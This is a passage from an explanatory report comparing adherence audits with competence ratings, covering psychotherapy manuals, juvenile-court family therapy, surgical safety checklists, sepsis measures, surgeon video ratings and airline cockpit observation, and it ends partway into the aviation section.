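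The deterioration included an increase in "complex communications", messages that carry two meanings at once, such as an offer of help that also blames the patient. Therapists were more active after training, so the number of these messages rose, but their share of what therapists said did not. The increase still concerned Henry and colleagues because their earlier research suggested that even a few such messages can do damage. In 1990, their paper *Patient and Therapist Introject, Interpersonal Process, and Differential Psychotherapy Outcome* (Henry, Schacht and Strupp) found that patients blamed themselves more when their therapists made more subtly hostile and controlling statements. The link to outcome is less certain in other treatments. Critchfield, Henry and colleagues (2007) looked for it in CBT for generalised anxiety and did not find the strong relationship they expected, although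 they had only eight patients in each of three outcome groups.

The increase in complex messages came from nine therapists who reported on a questionnaire that, at their worst, they rejected or blamed themselves. The other seven sent slightly fewer such messages after training. The four of the nine who blamed and controlled themselves also gained the most in adherence. Henry and colleagues suggest that these therapists watch their own behaviour closely and fear disapproval, which would make them conscientious about following the manual. Four therapists are too few to establish this, but it would help explain why adherence and outcome correlate so weakly, since the same trait could both raise adherence and damage the relationship with the patient.

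Patients did not clearly benefit from the training, although a clinic that checked only adherence would have judged it a success because therapists followed the manual much more closely afterwards. Bein, Anderson and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy*, found no better outcomes at the end of treatment among patients seen after the training, though a measure of dependency on other people showed some sign of benefit a year later. They also reviewed the 32 treatments that followed the training and judged that most of the therapists had not reached basic competence in the method, so the study can't show whether the method works when therapists use it skilfully. It also had no untrained control group, so another year of practice might explain some of the changes, but probably not such a large rise in adherence to this particular manual.

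### When the patient objects to the treatment

A requirement to follow the manual is hardest to defend when the patient has lost faith in the treatment. *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues, 1996) describes what therapists did in that situation. The study was correlational, with 30 depressed clients and four therapists, so it did not test the effect of changing what therapists do.

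The researchers counted how often therapists pointed out that one part of a client's experience affected another, as in "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed." Clients who heard more of these remarks were more depressed at the end of treatment, according to an independent interviewer. The correlation was 0.44 after adjustment for how depressed the clients had been at the start and whether they also took medication. But the researchers used three outcome measures at two points in the treatment, and the other five results were not significant.

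To explain it, they looked at sessions in which the therapeutic alliance was strained, for example because the client mistrusted the therapist or didn't want to do an exercise. Therapists often responded with more cognitive therapy. Some tried to persuade the client that the cognitive explanation was right, while others followed the manual's advice and treated the client's complaint as a distorted thought to challenge. Both responses seemed to make the strain worse. The therapist in the invented session did something similar when he asked a crying patient for evidence that nobody ever stays.

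The strain may have come first, however, in which case the same clients might have done badly whatever the therapist did.

Castonguay, Schut and colleagues then added a rule to the treatment in *Integrative Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (2004). Therapists followed the standard manual unless they saw signs of strain, either in the session or in a questionnaire clients filled in after each session about the therapist's empathy. If they saw such signs, they stopped following it and invited the client to talk about the problem, responded with empathy, and acknowledged whatever was fair in the client's criticism. They then returned to the manual, with either the same technique or another.

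The researchers alternately assigned 28 people with depression to this treatment or to a waiting list. The therapists were seven graduate students with no previous training in cognitive therapy for depression. Among the 21 people in the main analysis, those who received the treatment improved more, and their results compared well with those of earlier trials that had used experienced therapists. Ordinary cognitive therapy would probably also have produced more improvement than a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that the new rule helped. Although the treatment included a rule for leaving the manual, it still needed a check on adherence, and the researchers left one client out of the main analysis because her therapist had not followed the protocol.

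Other evidence on training therapists to handle strain is mixed. Boswell and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Eubanks and colleagues in which such training had no significant overall effect on patients' outcomes, though the results were better in CBT than in psychodynamic therapy. Hara (2020) found that therapists trained in CBT were warmer and less hostile during disagreements if they had also learned to use motivational interviewing when clients resisted. This suggests that training can improve the behaviour that got worse in the Vanderbilt study, at least if it covers what to do when a patient disagrees.

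### Family therapy in Washington's juvenile courts

The strongest case for monitoring how therapists deliver a treatment comes from Washington State. In 1997 its legislature began to fund programmes that had worked with young offenders elsewhere. One was functional family therapy (FFT), in which a therapist visits a family about 12 times over 90 days. The therapist helps the family to change a specific problem and then to use the same skills on other problems. Fourteen juvenile courts adopted FFT.

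When therapists had full caseloads, the courts placed the remaining eligible youths in a control group that received the usual court services. Some courts assigned youths at random, some took them in order of arrival, and others used their own judgement. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Outcome Evaluation of Washington State's Research-Based Programs for Juvenile Offenders* (2004) compared reconvictions over 18 months, adjusting for age, sex and measured risks.

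At first the programme appeared to have failed. The felony reconviction rate was 24.2% with FFT and 27.0% without it, and the difference was not significant. Youth Today's *The Pitch for High Fidelity* (2006) reports that Robert Barnoski, who ran the evaluation, said he "nearly fell out of" his chair when he saw the first data. The results looked very different once he divided the therapists by competence.

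| Group | Youths | Any reconviction | Felony | Violent felony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 313 | 49.6% | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| FFT, competent therapists | 181 | 44.1% | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| FFT, other therapists | 206 | 54.3% | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| All FFT | 387 | 49.6% | 24.2% | 6.2% |

Two differences from the control group were statistically significant: youths with competent therapists were reconvicted of felonies less often, and youths with the other therapists were reconvicted of violent felonies more often. The institute estimated that each dollar spent on FFT saved $10.69 in crime costs when therapists were competent and lost $4.18 when they were not. If competence explained the whole gap, bringing every therapist up to standard would have cut the felony reconviction rate under FFT from 24.2% to 16.7%.

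The ratings were rough. A state official who helped manage the therapists, along with consultants from the company that trained them, rated 33 therapists from memory and judged 16 to be competent. The official gave her ratings before she knew any of the results. Five therapists in the weaker group had low reoffending rates, however, and two in the stronger group had high ones. The institute suggests that the raters may have misjudged some therapists. Chance is another explanation, because the average therapist treated only about 12 of the youths. With a true reoffending rate of 25%, a therapist's observed rate would typically be off by about 12 percentage points.

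Courts had not randomly assigned youths to competent or incompetent therapists, but the competent therapists had slightly higher-risk cases on most measures, which should have made their results look worse. A more serious problem is that the competent therapists might have done well with any method. If so, monitoring could identify the weak therapists but might not improve them.

Sexton and Turner (2010) also found better results in Washington when therapists adhered closely to FFT, especially with higher-risk families, but they studied the same programme, so this is not independent confirmation. The institute found a similar pattern in Aggression Replacement Training, a group course in controlling anger. The felony reconviction rate was 18.8% in the 21 courts that an expert judged competent, 26.5% in the five others and 24.8% in the control group. However, the institute asked for these ratings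 after noticing that results varied between courts, and the expert rated whole courts instead of individual instructors.

In 2003 the legislature ordered standards for these programmes and barred courts from continuing with programmes that didn't meet them. FFT therapists now have to score at least 3 out of 6 for fidelity by the end of their first year to keep their certification. The results since then have been disappointing. *Functional Family Therapy in a Probation Setting* (Peterson, 2017) studied youths who started treatment between 2010 and 2012 and found no evidence that FFT reduced reoffending. *Washington State's Functional Family Therapy Program* (Washington State Institute for Public Policy, 2023) compared 5,835 cases treated between 2003 and 2017 with 21,991 eligible cases without FFT. After adjusting for measured differences, it found that 53.3% of the FFT group reoffended within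 18 months, against 43.2% of the others.

Therapists' scores made little difference to reoffending. In a subset of 2,478 cases, the reoffending rate was 9.4 percentage points above the comparison group's when therapists scored below 3, 11.4 points above when they scored from 3 to just under 4.5, and 11.2 points above when they scored 4.5 or higher.

This doesn't show that FFT causes crime, because youths chose their programme together with a probation counsellor, and those who chose FFT may have had problems that the data didn't capture. Most of the comparison group probably received some other treatment, although leaving out youths who had taken another evidence-based programme made little difference to the result. The best therapists may also have received the hardest cases, which would hide the benefit of their skill.

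The 2004 and 2023 results may also differ because the ratings measured different things. In the 2004 study, raters judged each therapist's overall competence. In the later study, supervisors scored how closely the therapist had followed the model in the previous week, which is nearer to adherence. If that explains the conflict, Washington's certification rule may be based on the less useful measure. The 2004 results are still a good reason to find out which therapists are doing badly, but given the later results, it isn't safe to assume that a fidelity score will identify them.

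### Manuals that allow adaptation

Some developers have tried to write flexibility into their manuals. DBT-PTSD, for example, has modules and if-then rules. In a modular treatment for children, a therapist treating anxiety could switch to a unit on behaviour problems if the child started refusing to go to school, then return to anxiety.

Weisz and colleagues (2012) compared modular treatment with standard manuals and usual care in a randomised trial of children with anxiety, depression or conduct problems. Children improved faster with the modular treatment, though later trials have not consistently repeated this advantage. The modular therapists were also following a protocol, so the 2012 result is not evidence for free improvisation. It suggests that a protocol works better when it covers the problems patients bring, including new ones that appear during treatment.

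The psychologist Philip Kendall, who developed a CBT programme for anxious children, uses the phrase "flexibility within fidelity" for a looser approach, in which the therapist keeps the essential parts of the treatment but adapts how she delivers them. For example, she must help an anxious child face what he fears, but she can choose the situations and turn the preparation into a game. In the invented session, the therapist could have put the homework sheet aside, talked with the patient about her husband, and worked on her belief later in the hour.

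Kendall's approach needs a list of a treatment's essential parts, but researchers have seldom tested the parts of treatments separately. The list therefore largely reflects the developer's opinion, and a therapist who drops an essential part can call it flexibility. Modular rules make such a departure easier to detect, but they can't anticipate every patient. Boswell and colleagues cite research by Owen and Hilsenroth that suggests patients may benefit when therapists who follow a treatment also use techniques from other approaches. An ordinary adherence check might count the use of those techniques as an error.

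### What a supervisor could require

A supervisor can reasonably require a novice to deliver the treatment largely as written to her first patients. She has no tested alternative, and the supervisor can't correct her use of a technique she never tries. The requirement should come with specific feedback on recordings, as the more successful Vanderbilt trainer gave, and with a rule for leaving the manual. If a patient objects or withdraws, the therapist should stop, ask about it, acknowledge what is fair and then return to the treatment. The evidence for this rule is preliminary, but following it takes only a few minutes of a session.

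The supervisor also needs to listen for impatience or blame, especially from a trainee who follows the manual very closely. Henry and colleagues also advise researchers not to select therapists whose personalities make them vulnerable to these effects. But a study of 16 therapists is too little evidence for turning anyone away, and a supervisor who listens to the recordings can respond to what the trainee does.

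An expert needs fewer rules about technique, but she should still have to take the safety steps, such as making a crisis plan for a suicidal patient. She should also measure her patients' symptoms regularly. According to Boswell and colleagues, there is convincing evidence that patients improve more when therapists receive this kind of feedback, especially patients who are not progressing as expected. That evidence is stronger than the evidence for requiring close adherence in any of these studies. She could otherwise depart from the manual whenever she can explain why, and the supervisor would review the case if the patient fell behind.

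Seniority alone shouldn't earn a therapist this freedom. In the Vanderbilt study, therapists who had received more hours of supervision earlier in their careers improved less in their adherence to the new method (*r* = −0.48), perhaps because their habits were more settled. A senior therapist who is learning a new treatment should therefore start under the same rules as a novice, until recordings of her sessions with several patients show that she can deliver it well.

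## Auditing checklists and rating surgeons in hospitals

Hospitals can check whether a surgical team carried out the steps on a checklist, or they can ask experts to rate how well the surgeon operated. Outcomes are easier to measure in surgery than in psychotherapy, because a surgeon may operate on hundreds of patients a year and recording a death doesn't require a rater's judgment.

### Eight hospitals and a 19-item checklist

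The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The team stops three times to go through it aloud. At the "sign in", before anaesthesia, staff confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. At the "time out", before the first incision, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon reviews the critical steps, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics. At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needles, sponges or instruments are missing, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

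An auditor can verify some of these items, such as the sponge count, but others are conversations, which are harder to check. A surgeon who mutters "no concerns" while the nurses are unpacking instruments can get the same tick as one who warns them that the patient may bleed heavily.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

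The researchers also measured adherence to six safety steps, including checking the patient's airway, giving antibiotics within an hour before the incision and counting the sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. However, the results for each hospital don't fit well with the explanation that complications fell because teams followed the steps more often.

| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
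|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Complications fell most at hospital 5, where the adherence score stayed at zero. Across the eight hospitals, the rise in adherence correlated with the fall in complications at about −0.39, or about −0.07 without hospital 5. Eight hospitals are far too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but an auditor with only the adherence scores could not have identified the hospitals where complications fell most.

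Hospital 5 did change a great deal. The share of its patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and completed sponge counts rose from none to 92.4%. Infections at the surgical site fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But none of its patients had a documented airway evaluation after the hospital adopted the checklist, so none counted as having received all six steps. An all-or-nothing score can hide almost any improvement if one step is always missing.

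Hospital 1's result is harder to explain. It was already carrying out the six steps for 94% of patients, so its score had almost no room to rise, yet its complications fell by more than a third. The checklist also required introductions, briefings and debriefings, and the hospital had held no formal briefings before. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams did these things. Better communication might explain the improvement, or the staff may have been more careful because they knew about the project, which is called the Hawthorne effect. The researchers found that an observer's presence in the operating room did not explain the fall in complications, but teams without an observer could also have known that their hospital was taking part.

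The study had no control group. Haynes and colleagues kept it to less than a year so that gradual improvements in surgery would have little time to affect the results, and they found no significant change in the mix of patients by age, urgency or type of anaesthetic. The short duration and stable patient mix make a general trend an unlikely explanation for such a large fall, but they don't rule out other changes the hospitals made at the same time.

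### Near-perfect compliance in Ontario

Ontario's health ministry announced that it would publish how often each hospital used a surgical checklist. Reported compliance was 92% from April to June 2010 and at least 98% after that. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures.

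The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before hospitals introduced the checklist and 0.65% afterwards, not a significant change. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Unplanned returns to the operating room became less common, but deep vein thrombosis became more common. With so many outcomes measured, some significant changes in each direction would be likely even if the checklist had no effect.

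The checklist may still have had some effect on deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.80 to 1.03, which corresponds to anything from about 150 fewer deaths to about 20 more among the 106,370 procedures after adoption. But the result rules out an effect as large as earlier studies had suggested. A meta-analysis of three before-and-after studies had put the risk of death with a checklist at 0.57 times the risk without one.

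Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, but this does not seem to explain the weak result. About 61% of the procedures were day surgery, and a fifth were eye operations, in which deaths are rare with or without a checklist. But the death rate also fell only slightly among higher-risk patients, from 1.71% to 1.58% for inpatients and from 4.51% to 4.12% for emergency patients. Neither change was statistically significant, and both were proportionally about the same as the overall fall.

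Urbach and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that staff did not use the checklist properly. Most hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. Apart from the original WHO study, the studies that found large effects had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used much longer checklists that covered the patient's whole stay. The other explanation is that the early studies exaggerated the benefit. Of the thousands of hospitals that have adopted checklists, some will have improved by chance, and those are the most likely to publish their results.

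Ontario's compliance figures can't show which of these explanations is right. A designated coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, judged whether the team had completed the checklist, and the ministry published the result under the hospital's name. The surgeon and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted the figures in an editorial that accompanied the study. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) gives his view in its title. Even if the figures were accurate, they couldn't show whether better compliance went with fewer deaths, because almost every hospital had the same score.

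### What observers and recordings find

Leape's suspicion fits the results of a study in which someone other than the surgical team did the checking. Salgado, Barber and Danic used a "black box" audio recorder in the operating room and scored how faithfully teams carried out a modified version of the WHO checklist. Teams executed it precisely 73.6% of the time, compared with a previously reported figure of 97.6%, which implies a failure rate about eleven times as high. Part of the gap may be due to a stricter standard, since a team can complete a checklist without executing it precisely, but a hospital that relied on the reported figure would still have thought it had almost nothing to fix.

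*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found poor adherence to individual checklist items at a children's hospital. It blamed the way the hospital had implemented and publicized the checklist, which suggests that discipline alone would not have solved the problem. Staff who don't know why team members introduce themselves will probably treat the introductions as a formality.

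Poor execution is common elsewhere too. The systematic review *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* covers 13 studies of compliance. Teams started the checklist in over 90% of operations, but observed completion rates varied widely. Teams did best at the time out and worst at the sign out, which they completed less than half the time. The sign out comes when the surgeon may be leaving and the next patient is waiting. An audit that records only whether the team "used the checklist" would miss this, because it could count a team that started the list but abandoned it after the incision.

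Better use of a surgical checklist may be associated with better results. A report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) describes Safe Surgery 2015, a project in South Carolina. Observers' records suggest that teams completed at least 80% of the checklist items in about half of all cases. Performance was related to teamwork and to whether surgeons supported the checklist. Where teams always stopped at all three points in the checklist, staff were more likely to say they would feel safe as patients there, and the checklist was more strongly associated with averting complications. The association with complications appears to rest on staff reports, since the project was still studying the effect on clinical outcomes. Those reports may be biased, because people who like a checklist may both use it more carefully and give it more credit.

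### How sicker patients distort compliance figures

A Dutch hospital produced seemingly much stronger evidence that completing the checklist matters. According to Urbach and colleagues, the hospital made the checklist mandatory, but teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, patients with a fully completed checklist had far lower odds of dying (an odds ratio of 0.23). The odds ratio was 1.16 for patients with a partly completed checklist, not a significant difference, and 1.57 for patients with none.

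In these figures, a full checklist appears to prevent most deaths, and skipping it appears to make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. That apparent harm is hard to believe, and more likely arises because teams skip the checklist when they are rushing to save someone. Urbach and colleagues think such selection probably explains much of it.

An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose a hospital performs 9,000 planned operations with a 1% death rate and 1,000 emergency operations with a 10% death rate. The checklist has no effect on any patient. Teams complete it in 90% of planned operations but only 40% of emergencies.

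| | Operations | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist completed | 8,500 | 121 | 1.4% |
| Checklist not completed | 1,500 | 69 | 4.6% |

A hospital could find that patients without a completed checklist die more than three times as often, even if the checklist is useless. It would have to compare patients with and without a completed checklist separately for planned operations and emergencies to discover this. Even then, some emergencies are more severe than others, and the records may not show which.

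The bias can also make a checklist look worse than it is. Teams might hurry through the checklist before routine operations and take it seriously when they are worried about a patient. If they completed it in half of the planned operations and 90% of the emergencies, the death rate would be 2.5% with the checklist and 1.2% without it. A checklist that had no effect would therefore look dangerous, and so could a moderately useful one.

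Sicker patients also affect a hospital's compliance score directly, because more of the rules apply to them. One of the six steps Haynes and colleagues measured was having enough intravenous lines in place if the team expected the patient to lose at least 500 ml of blood. This step applied to only 953 of their 7,688 patients. A hospital that does many major operations therefore has more chances to fail an all-or-nothing test than one that mostly removes cataracts, even if its staff are equally careful.

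### A randomised rollout in Norway

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the checklist at random and counting every patient, whether or not the team completed it. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, came close to this in two Norwegian hospitals. They used a stepped wedge design, drawing lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties would start using the checklist, at intervals of three to four weeks. During the rollout, some specialties had switched and others had not, so the researchers could compare them and allow for changes over time.

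The complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the second figure includes only the 2,263 operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist. Teams used only some of it in another 613 operations and none of it in 207. Excluding those operations reintroduces the risk of selection bias, since those patients may have been the most urgent. Haugen and colleagues also report the result for all operations, in which complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4, to about 12.4%.

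These figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 operations without a full checklist. That is higher than the 11.5% with one, as the Dutch results would suggest, but lower than the 19.9% before the rollout. Partial use may have helped, or complications may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the checklist.

The mix of operations is one such reason, since orthopaedics accounted for 33% of operations before the switch and 55% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for specialty, urgency, patients' general health and the date, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist. But they randomised five specialties, not thousands of patients, so if something else improved in one or two specialties around the time of their switch, an adjustment might not remove its effect.

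The trial did not settle whether the checklist saves lives. The overall death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the change was not statistically significant. The rate did fall significantly in the smaller hospital, from 1.9% to 0.2%, but a result in one of two hospitals is weak evidence when the overall result could be chance.

The Norwegian and Ontario results are less contradictory than they look. Haugen and colleagues counted minor as well as major complications, using diagnosis codes that they checked against medical records, and their baseline complication rate was five times Ontario's. Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative data and acknowledge that they may have missed some changes in complications as a result. The Norwegian hospitals also gave each specialty standardized training. Checklists may prevent a fair number of complications when hospitals introduce them with care,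 but few when hospitals are simply ordered to use them.

Other studies have had inconsistent results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American hospital that added team training, monitoring and coaching. Its death rate did not improve (0.9% before, 1.0% after). The infection rate after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but it did not fall significantly in the other six specialties or overall. An improvement in bowel surgery is plausible because the risk of infection is high, but this was the only significant result among the seven specialties.

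Where the checklist works, it probably does so by changing the care that patients receive. In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) used the Norwegian data to test whether good use of the checklist led to better care, and whether better care led to fewer complications. Antibiotics are the clearest example in the original WHO study. Three hospitals started giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. Across the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. An auditor could therefore learn more about whether a checklist is helping by checking when antibiotics were given than by checking whether the box was ticked.

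### Process scores and the sepsis bundle

Regulators have applied the same idea to whole hospitals. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, publishes how often hospitals take recommended steps, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients. Werner and Bradlow (2006), in *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates*, compared these scores with deaths from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals with better scores tended to have lower death rates, but the differences were small, so the scores were a poor guide to where a patient was most likely to survive.

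We should expect a small difference even when the steps work. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of dying from 10% to 8%, and one hospital gives it to 95% of eligible patients while another gives it to 85%. The drug would be well worth giving, but the difference in its use would make the first hospital's death rate only 0.2 percentage points lower. Differences in nursing, diagnosis or how ill the patients are could easily outweigh that. The score could still be useful for making sure that patients get the drug, but it would be a bad way to rank hospitals by quality.

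The dispute over sepsis is about whether the required steps are the right ones. Since 2015 Medicare has required hospitals to report on a set of steps, called SEP-1, for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff must, for example, take blood cultures, give antibiotics, measure lactate (a sign that the body is short of oxygen) and give fluids to certain patients, all within set times. Medicare later included SEP-1 in a programme that adjusts hospitals' payments.

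SEP-1 is also all-or-nothing. A patient who gets antibiotics within half an hour but whose second lactate test is a few minutes late fails the measure, just like a patient who never gets antibiotics. Sicker patients also require more steps, since a patient in shock needs fluids and perhaps drugs to raise blood pressure. Staff therefore have the most chances to fail with the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die, and this can make compliance look more protective than it is. But some very sick patients are easy to recognise and get treatment at once, while others with vague symptoms wait for hours, which can make compliance look less protective than it is.

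A systematic review by Ford and colleagues (2025) in *Annals of Internal Medicine* found no moderate- or high-level evidence that complying with the SEP-1 bundle, or introducing it, reduces deaths. This is a reason to doubt that hospital payments should depend on the whole bundle, with its deadlines, though not a reason to delay antibiotics for a patient in septic shock. Tying payment to the bundle can also do harm, because the most reliable way for a doctor to meet an antibiotic deadline is to treat many people who turn out not to have sepsis.

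### Rating how surgeons operate

None of these measures covers the operation itself. The WHO checklist includes the surgeon's warning about blood loss but nothing about how she handles a blood vessel.

The standard method for scoring surgeons' technical skill is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skill (OSATS), which surgeons and education researchers at the University of Toronto developed in the 1990s. Trainees move between stations and perform a set task at each, such as joining two pieces of bowel, usually on a model. An expert watches and fills in a checklist of steps for that task and a global rating scale. The scale is for scoring general qualities from 1 to 5, including respect for tissue, economy of movement, instrument handling and planning ahead.

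Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with experts' global ratings of the same performances. The global ratings were more reliable from station to station and distinguished better between levels of training. On a checklist, a trainee who places each stitch cleanly gets the same mark as one who needs three attempts and tears the tissue. An experienced surgeon who combines two steps may also lose marks. The result depends on expert raters and on trainees who differ widely in ability. Fully trained surgeons differ less, so they would be harder to tell apart on any scale.

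OSATS has the same limitation as a role-play in psychotherapy. The trainee operates on a model that doesn't bleed, and she knows she is being examined. Researchers had to rate real operations to find out whether technical skill affects patients' outcomes.

### Skill ratings and complications

In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) had surgeons in Michigan each submit one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a common operation for severe obesity. A panel of other surgeons, who didn't know whose operation they were watching, rated each video on a scale adapted from OSATS. The researchers then compared each surgeon's ratings with the outcomes of all of that surgeon's gastric bypass patients in a statewide registry.

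Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had considerably more complications than patients of the highest-rated quarter, and more of them died. Their operations also took longer, and they were more likely to need another operation or be readmitted. No study of therapists' adherence or competence has found such a clear difference in outcomes this important.

Surprisingly, one video per surgeon was enough to show a link between the ratings and complications. A single recording is a poor sample of a therapist's work, and these surgeons chose their own videos, presumably avoiding their worst days. Random error in the ratings would normally weaken such a link. The link was clear anyway, so either one operation represents a surgeon better than one session represents a therapist, or the real differences between these surgeons were very large. Patients vary less under anaesthesia than in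 conversation, which may be part of the reason. Having many raters for each video also helped.

The outcomes were better measured too. If a surgeon's true complication rate is 10%, her observed rate over 500 patients will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points. Over 12 patients, about the average caseload in Washington's first evaluation of family therapists, it would typically be off by nearly 9 points.

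The evidence is a correlation across surgeons, with only a handful in each quarter. Highly rated surgeons also tended to perform the operation more often. They may have had more experienced assistants, chosen their patients more carefully or noticed complications sooner. Adjusting for patients' recorded illnesses does not remove these differences. Patients were not assigned to surgeons at random, and no experiment could have made a surgeon less skilful to measure the effect.

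Researchers have since found similar links in other operations. In *Association Between Surgeon Technical Skills and Patient Outcomes*, Stulberg and colleagues (2020) found that patients of higher-rated surgeons had fewer complications after bowel surgery. Curtis and colleagues (2020) rated videos of keyhole surgery for rectal cancer and found that better technique went with better short-term results. These studies make it less likely that the Michigan result was due to chance or specific to gastric bypass, but they compare surgeons who may differ in ways other than technique.

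Skill does not predict every outcome. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, Scally and colleagues (2016) looked at the Michigan surgeons' patients a year after their operations and found no association between the surgeons' ratings and how much weight the patients had lost. This makes sense if technique matters mainly for bleeding, leaks and infection. Once a bypass has healed, the patient's weight probably depends more on how the operation changes her appetite and what she eats than on how neatly the surgeon stitched. A hospital that judged its video ratings by weight loss would wrongly conclude that they had no value.

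### Computer ratings of surgical video

Keyhole and robotic surgery already produce video, so rating skill mainly requires expert surgeons' time. If five surgeons rate a 20-minute edited recording, they spend more than an hour and a half on it in total. Software could rate every operation instead of one or two.

Kiyasseh and colleagues (2023) developed a system that rates surgeons' skill from video of robotic operations. They found that it underrated some groups of surgeons and overrated others. Training it to focus on the parts of the video that human experts considered important reduced this bias. A hospital that checked only the system's average agreement with experts could easily miss the bias. As with language models that rate therapy, scoring more recordings would not remove it.

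Agreement with expert ratings does not show that a system's scores predict patient outcomes. The Michigan study linked complications to ratings made by human surgeons, and a system that reproduces such ratings imperfectly might lose the part of the surgeons' judgement that predicted complications. For instance, it might reward speed, which is easy to detect, and miss rough handling of tissue. The system should be tested as Birkmeyer and colleagues tested human ratings, by checking whether its scores predict complications.

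### Choosing between an audit and a skill rating

A compliance form is the cheapest measure a hospital can collect, since a nurse already in the room can fill it in, but it is also the easiest to game. Reported compliance can reach 99% without anyone lying, because a nurse who has to record an answer before the next patient arrives will usually tick the box if the team completed most of the checklist.

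Audio recordings and unannounced observers cost more but are much harder to fool, and a random sample of a few dozen operations is enough to reveal a problem as large as the one Salgado and colleagues found. If 26% of checklists go wrong, the chance of finding at most one failure in a sample of 30 is about 0.1%. The sample should include nights and emergencies, when teams are most likely to skip steps, and the hospital should report those separately so that it doesn't penalise units for taking the sickest patients.

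Surgeons can inflate a video rating by submitting their best operation. The hospital can prevent this by choosing the recordings itself, though a surgeon who knows a camera is running may still take more care than usual. Raters who recognise a colleague's technique can also be biased, so it is better to have the videos rated at another hospital.

The evidence for the two measures also differs in kind. A randomised rollout supports the checklist, but it covered only two hospitals, and a much larger study of ordinary use found little benefit. Video ratings are more strongly linked to complications, but only in studies that compared one surgeon with another. Those studies support using the ratings to find surgeons who may need help, but they don't establish that coaching a low-rated surgeon would reduce her complications to the level of a high-rated one.

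Complication and death rates can't replace checklist audits or surgeon ratings. If about 0.2% of patients die after an operation, a typical surgeon who performs 500 of them will lose one patient on average. A surgeon whose patients die twice as often still has a 13% chance of losing none. She may operate on thousands of people before her record looks clearly worse than her colleagues', whereas a panel of her peers could watch her operate within a week.

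## Judging departures from procedure in cockpits and control rooms

Fatal airline accidents are so rare that nearly all pilots, including careless ones, have never had one. Airlines therefore need another way to find out whether crews follow procedures and how well they cope when something goes wrong. One way is to send a trained observer on ordinary flights.

### An observer in the jump seat

The best-known programme of this kind is the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). It grew out of a 1990s project in which University of Texas researchers studied whether pilots used the teamwork skills they had learned in training. Observers sat in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, on 480 Delta flights. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) describe how the researchers then began to record threats and errors too. They reasoned that crews face threats and make errors every day, and that safety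 depends on how they manage them.

A threat is something the crew has to deal with but didn't cause, such as a thunderstorm or a malfunction. An error is something the crew did or failed to do. The observer records each one, how the crew responded and what happened next. An error may have no effect, lead to another error, or put the aircraft in an "undesired state", such as the wrong speed or altitude.

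LOSA counts an error as mismanaged if it turned out badly, whatever the crew did about it, so the mismanagement rate depends partly on luck. If two crews missed the same altitude callout and responded identically, but the autopilot happened to level off only one aircraft, LOSA would count only the other crew's error as mismanaged.

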